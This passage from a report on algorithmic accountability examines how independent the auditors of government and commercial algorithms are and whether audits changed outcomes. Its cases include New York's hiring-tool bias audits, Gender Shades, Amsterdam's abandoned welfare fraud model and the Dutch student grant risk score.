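| Payment | Usually the auditee | Usually parliament, though a hostile government may cut the budget | Mostly donors, with small fees from agencies |
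| Selection | Usually the auditee | The law names the office, and the office picks its targets | Agencies or their donors decide whether to join |
| Scope and access | Whatever the contract allows | Legal powers, which agencies sometimes defy | Contracts and voluntary agreements; UN agencies can refuse |
| Publication | Usually the client decides | The office publishes, within secrecy laws | Depends on its founding rules |

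State audit offices do best on all four in a working democracy, though not where the government controls the chief auditor. Even a sound office may be too lenient with a system it advised on. An office that helps a ministry write its fairness criteria should probably assign the audit to staff who took no part in that work.

Most of these terms are still undecided for a pooled humanitarian body. The shared funding that SAFE AI's designers propose would solve much of the payment problem if enough donors contributed. With a single auditor, agencies could not shop around, but an agency that expected a bad result could decline to join or leave. Donors could prevent this by funding high-risk systems only in agencies that stay in. The body should also announce every departure, unlike METR's pilot, which let companies leave silently.

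The body could cheaply copy two features of the Gujarat scheme. It could draw lots to decide which of its teams audits which agency, and it could pay a local university to revisit a sample of the households each team had interviewed. It also needs a firm rule on publication from the start. A targeting report may have to leave out a camp's location or details that would identify a family, but an agency should not be able to remove an exclusion error from the report because it is embarrassing.

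Private firms are the least independent auditors under ordinary contracts, but governments can change the contract. England already does this for the accounts of local councils. Most councils have joined a scheme in which a separate company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, picks a private audit firm for each of them and sets the scale of fees. The council pays but has little say over who audits it. A government could buy audits of fraud models in the same way, with the state audit office choosing the firms and publishing the results.

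The English scheme also shows how this can go wrong. In 2020 an official review by Tony Redmond concluded that fees needed to rise by at least a quarter. Firms were short of qualified staff, few of whom wanted the work, and auditors completed only about 1% of the 2022–23 audits by the deadline. Low fees were not the only cause. The researchers in Gujarat, by contrast, had deliberately set fees high enough to pay for honest work.

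## Whether audits of algorithmic systems have changed outcomes

Honest audits are worth paying for only if somebody acts on them. An audit can lead to four kinds of change, listed here in rising order of value to affected people:

1. Someone publishes a report.
2. The organisation alters the system.
3. The organisation withdraws the system.
4. The people whom the system harmed get compensation.

Most audits of government algorithms have ended with a report and a promise of changes. Sweden's social insurance agency and the city of Rotterdam went further and withdrew their models. These outcomes are only a rough measure of an audit's value. Withdrawing a fraud model helps nobody if caseworkers then pick out the same people by instinct, and a good audit of a sound system should lead to no changes.

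### New York's published bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion but not benefits. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

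The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Black women with white men. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or from the share of the group that scores above the median if the tool only scores them. The median measure can mislead, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth could reject nearly every woman even though half of the women scored above the median.

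The law does not require a tool to achieve any particular result in its audit. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants half as often as white ones complies by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Coverage depends on how they use a tool, so one employer may need an audit while another with identical software does not. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

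In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other 373. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may think the law does not cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it does not want to disclose. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

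Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuous violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination claim. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

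Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the results from the earlier collection than it seems to, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios. The quality of the work was often poor. Some auditors had no real applicants, so they made up scores with a random number generator. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate.

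The most common fault was missing data, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 45 of the women and 50 of the men. The impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90. Now suppose that another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between two limits:

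lowest rate = 45 ÷ (100 + 40) = 32%

highest rate = (45 + 40) ÷ (100 + 40) = 61%

The ratio could then be anything from 0.64 to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share below 0.8 would be 28%.

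### One breach or seventeen

DCWP, the city department that enforces the hiring law, told the city council that it had received few complaints and would take "an education-first approach". In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors published a much more critical account of the law's first two years.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one breach of the city's AI hiring law. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers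 with a published audit, so the review left out every employer that had not published one, where the worst breaches are likely to be.

To find out why so few people complained, the auditors also called the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. If most real complaints also get lost, the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

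Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential breaches the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

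DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, arrived in 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale advises employers to list their automated hiring tools, but the headline points of its alert concern prices, subscriptions and AI in general and mention no penalty under the hiring law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

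Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This counts as withdrawal, though the prospect of an audit prompted it, not an auditor's finding. Nobody can tell whether employers in the city now discriminate less, because nobody knows which of them use the tools.

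### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known audit that changed a product is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone and sex. All three products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and far worse on darker-skinned women.

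Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first study | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
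| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The three companies named in the audit cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points in little more than a year. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had error rates for these women about as high as those of the named companies in 2017. This is consistent with the explanation that public embarrassment made the named companies act.

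The audit probably caused much of the improvement, since the named companies released new versions soon after it and improved most for the group it had highlighted, but the table does not show how much. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not choose the companies at random, and all five had commercial reasons to improve. The named companies knew which benchmark the researchers had used, and could have tuned their products to its 1,270 photographs without improving them as much for everyone else.

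A lower error rate also does not mean that the people in the photographs are better off, since some of them might prefer that no software classify their faces. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, more than two years after *Gender Shades*. The study had given campaigners evidence, but the companies evidently acted when they did because of the protests.

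### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam tried to do everything right before it launched Smart Check, a welfare fraud model meant to pick out new applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports later investigated the project with two partner publications and obtained far more material than it had in Rotterdam.

The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and trained it on past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but not nationality, sex or age. The city paid outside consultants to review the work. It also consulted a council that represents people on benefits, and the council opposed the whole idea.

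The first tests found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The facts it used were evidently correlated with origin, as in Rotterdam. Engineers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. The model was then ready for a trial by the measures the city had chosen.

For three months in 2023, the city ran the model on real applications, with people checking the results. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

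The pilot revealed problems that the earlier tests could not, because those tests used people whom caseworkers had already decided to investigate, who differ from typical applicants. Engineers had balanced the model's errors among the people in the tests, but this did not guarantee balance among the applicants in the pilot. An outside auditor who had certified Smart Check on the earlier test results would have approved a model that then failed in use.

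Amsterdam is the clearest example of testing that stopped a system, and it did so before the city began using the system routinely. Because the city did most of the testing itself, the example supports the case for pilots more than for outside auditors. However, the city knew that outsiders were watching and had promised its critics that it would stop if the model was unfair.

Critics of such models could reasonably ask why the city needed a pilot to reach the conclusion the benefit recipients' council had reached at the start. Supporters could reply that the council objected on principle and would have opposed even an accurate and even-handed model. Because of the pilot, the city could decide without settling whether that principle was right.

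### The Dutch student grants

The Dutch student grant scandal is the only one of these cases to reach the last step. Students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate. Inspectors could visit the address and question neighbours. A student who failed the check had to repay money and often faced a fine.

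The score used three facts:

- the type of education, with vocational students scoring higher than university students
- age, with younger students generally scoring higher
- the distance to the parents' address, with shorter distances scoring higher

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO's algorithm scored more than 350,000 students. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO classed students who scored 60 or more as high risk. The rules used no machine learning and no data on origin, and many engineers would have called them harmless. DUO used them for more than ten years.

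In June 2023 journalists at Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency reported on students who had challenged DUO's accusations in court. They had asked lawyers about these students, 97% of whom had a migration background. The figure could not prove that the score was biased, because inspectors or neighbours might have caused the pattern, or students with a migration background might have gone to court more often. But the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, was alarmed enough to have DUO stop using the score while others investigated.

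The consultancy PwC examined the checks as a whole, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, examined the score. DUO had no record of students' ethnicity, which is a common difficulty in audits, and European privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has records of where residents and their parents were born, but could not hand over a list of names.

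### Measuring bias without anyone's ethnicity

The solution relied on the simplicity of the score. It sorted students into four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands, which makes 160 combinations. Everyone with the same combination got the same score. Algorithm Audit therefore did not need to know any individual's background. It needed only the number of students of each background in each combination, and Statistics Netherlands could supply those numbers, rounded to the nearest ten and with very small groups removed. An auditor can then calculate:

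high-risk rate for a group = the group's students in high-risk combinations ÷ all of the group's students

The result is exact except for rounding and the omission of small groups. It showed that students with a non-European migration background had received high scores more often. An auditor could use the same method on a proxy means test that sorts households by roof material, number of children and district, if a statistics office holds the missing information. The method would work less well for a model with 315 inputs, because almost every person would have a unique combination of values.

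Algorithm Audit also tried a method for cases where no statistics office can help. A clustering program sorts students into groups using only the three facts. It starts with everyone in one group, finds the group within which the high-risk label varies most, splits it in two and repeats. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data before they began and later used it to test whether the groups really differed, because a program that searches for differences will find some by chance.

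For 2014, the last year in which all types of student could get the grant, the program found three clusters among about 215,000 students:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

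The program did not use the last column, which the researchers added afterwards from the national statistics. They found that the cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the most students of non-European background.

As a rough estimate from the table, about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others would have been rated high risk if both groups had been equally likely to get that rating within each cluster. The real gap was probably wider, because the combinations that scored highest within a cluster probably also contained the most students with a non-European background.

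The clustering is less impressive than it first appears because the score depends on only three facts, and a program that groups students by those facts is almost bound to separate high scores from low ones. A person then has to work out who is in the worst-treated cluster and why. Dutch auditors would quickly think of migration when they saw vocational students living near their parents, but an auditor new to the country might not. Holstege and colleagues, most of whom worked for Algorithm Audit, say that their tool cannot by itself establish unlawful discrimination and should serve as a starting point for experts.

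Neither method could show whether the high-risk students had broken the rules more often, because DUO knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students it had investigated. Under European law, a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. DUO had never properly justified its three criteria, so it had little basis for defending the disparity.

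### From apology to repayment

Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. Figures from Statistics Netherlands confirmed the pattern in May. In November Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, an average of roughly €6,000 each. The scheme covers students of every background whom DUO had penalised through the flawed process, so the agency did not have to ask people to prove their ethnicity. Further compensation followed in 2026.

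Repayment cannot undo all the harm. It does not give a degree to a student who dropped out in 2015 because she could not pay the fine. Most of the 350,000 students with a score lost no money, but inspectors visited some of them at home because of where their parents lived.

The minister had already stopped the use of the score when the journalists published, so the audits did not cause that change. They measured a disparity across the whole student population that had previously been alleged from court cases, and the government accepted the finding. DUO could hardly dispute it because it came from DUO's own records combined with the government's own statistics, whereas DUO could have contested lawyers' recollections for years.

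### Which kinds of audit had effects

A survey gives a broader view than these prominent cases. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples from journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They looked for documented effects in the reports and in the news, and defined effects broadly enough that even press coverage of a neglected harm could count. They still concluded that only some audits led to real accountability.

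| Who did the audit | Effects that the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear; press coverage and occasional reforms |
| Campaign groups | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, systems abolished |
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms |
| Governments | Fines and new standards |
| Outside reviews that companies commissioned | Reforms and promises of reform |
| Law firms | Systems changed or abolished and secret contracts disclosed, all by one non-profit firm |
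| Consultancies | One set a precedent for policy; otherwise unclear or unstated |

Cases brought by Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped to end a Home Office algorithm that sorted visa applications and the one that set A-level grades in 2020. The commercial law firms in the survey treat most of their work as confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether their audits led clients to repair many systems.

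Academic audits had the most visible effects when researchers publicly named the organisation they audited and journalists, campaigners or regulators then took up the findings. *Gender Shades* is the survey's leading example. Raji co-wrote both the survey and the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, but others would probably have chosen the example too because it is strong.

A small number of the surveyed studies examined how a system affected the people and institutions around it, for instance by running workshops with families and social workers about a child welfare model. A third of their abstracts mentioned accountability, compared with 14% for studies of a product or model alone. These studies also more often included demands on lawmakers. The word counts do not show whether lawmakers acted on those demands.

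The table is a weak basis for ranking auditors by effectiveness. Birhane and colleagues gathered academic studies systematically but hand-picked examples from the other fields, and people tend to remember the examples that worked. Campaigners also choose systems they hope to abolish, whereas a consultant's client usually hopes to keep its system. Consultants might have looked more effective if they had audited the systems campaigners chose.

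### What else was happening

In every case where a system changed, somebody besides the auditor was pressing for it.

| Case | Furthest change | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Published audits; some employers avoided the tools | A new mayor took office in January 2026, weeks after the comptroller's report |
| *Gender Shades* | More accurate products | Press coverage and competition between the companies |
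| Amsterdam | Withdrawal before full launch | Opposition from benefit recipients; earlier Dutch scandals |
| Dutch student grants | Compensation | Journalists, years of court cases and a change of government |

Both Dutch cases followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and after that Dutch ministers could not treat a discriminatory risk score as a technical matter. Bruins also belonged to a new party whose founder, Pieter Omtzigt, had become well known for exposing the scandal. The same audit of DUO might have had little effect in 2014.

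In New York, the tougher enforcement of 2026 may have more to do with the election than with the comptroller. The mayor appointed Levine, who already had a reputation for strict enforcement. A fair test of the audit's effect would be whether DCWP now makes changes that the comptroller recommended and that a strict commissioner would not have made anyway, such as repairing the hotline.

The British exam algorithm of 2020 shows the risk of giving auditors too much credit. It lowered about two in five of the grades that teachers had predicted. Students protested, newspapers covered the story, Foxglove helped one student prepare a legal challenge, and the government backed down four days after the results came out. Because the protests, press coverage and legal challenge worked together, it is impossible to know whether the government would have backed down without any one of them.

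A decision to withdraw a system can also make an audit possible. An agency that has already decided to drop a model loses little by giving it to reporters, so investigators may get the best access to systems that are being withdrawn. Rotterdam, for example, handed over its model after it had stopped using it. In such cases the record shows both an audit and a withdrawal, even though the audit didn't cause the withdrawal.

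### The audits nobody writes about

Audits that change nothing seldom leave a record, so successful audits look more typical than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 100 audits lead to a change, and that journalists and researchers write about all ten but only ten of the other 90. A reader of those 20 accounts would conclude that half of all audits work, when only one in ten does. Some audits are indeed missing from the public record, such as those that employers in New York paid for and never posted.

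Public inquiries sometimes find that an earlier audit failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent Australian watchdog, investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and fairer procedures, but did not establish that raising debts by averaging income was unlawful. Ministers and officials cited the investigation in the scheme's defence, and the government kept raising debts this way for more than two years. It stopped in November 2019, shortly before conceding in a court case that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. In 2023, a royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about their legal advice.

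Australian claimants got far more money back than Dutch students did, but through the courts, after an official investigation had failed them. The investigation may even have delayed their repayment by making the scheme look respectable, which makes it a very strong example for critics who worry about audit washing.

The opposite bias exists too. An agency may drop a bad model because it expects an audit, or fix one after a confidential review, without any researcher hearing of it. There could be many such cases, but anyone who sells confidential audits benefits from claiming so, and such a claim needs some evidence, such as dated records of what the client changed.

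Researchers can isolate an audit's effect only by comparing audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. Such comparisons in Gujarat and Brazil found that audits backed by penalties changed behaviour, but those audits concerned pollution and public money. The study of humanitarian verification had no unaudited group. Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on benefits or aid algorithms. A government with 300 local offices could run one cheaply by drawing lots for which offices' systems to audit first, then comparing wrongful refusals at audited and unaudited offices a year later.

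The city had wanted the Smart Check model and gave it up after seeing the test results, so testing very likely ended it. *Gender Shades* likely sped up fixes to the products it named. The audits of DUO probably made compensation larger and faster, though a determined parliament might have achieved the same without them. There is little evidence that New York's compulsory audits have made any hiring tool fairer.

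### Conditions that recur

Where change followed an audit, the most consistent condition was that a person or body with power over the system wanted to use the finding. The Dutch education minister could stop DUO's score within days, and Amsterdam's city government could end its own project. Microsoft and IBM controlled their own products and risked losing customers. In New York, by contrast, the auditor reports to the employer, the employer decides whether to publish, and the responsible department hardly checked for two years.

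To change outcomes, an audit finding also has to be public and name who is responsible. Buolamwini and Gebru published each company's error rates for facial analysis of people with dark skin, rather than only describing a general problem. Anyone could check those rates, and each company would want to lower its own. A report that six unnamed agencies have weak controls puts no particular minister under pressure to fix them.

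Organisations changed more easily when they had an alternative to the algorithm. Amsterdam's caseworkers were already handling applications, and DUO could pick students at random. An aid agency in a famine rarely has an easy alternative, so the same finding might lead it to adjust the formula and keep using it.

Compensation also required a list of the people to pay. DUO knew whom it had penalised, when and for how much, and the Australian government knew whose debts it had calculated by averaging. A job seeker in New York whom a tool screened out in 2023 may never have known that the tool existed, and the employer may have deleted her application. A family that an aid formula left out may be just as hard to trace, unless the agency keeps the names of the people it turned away.
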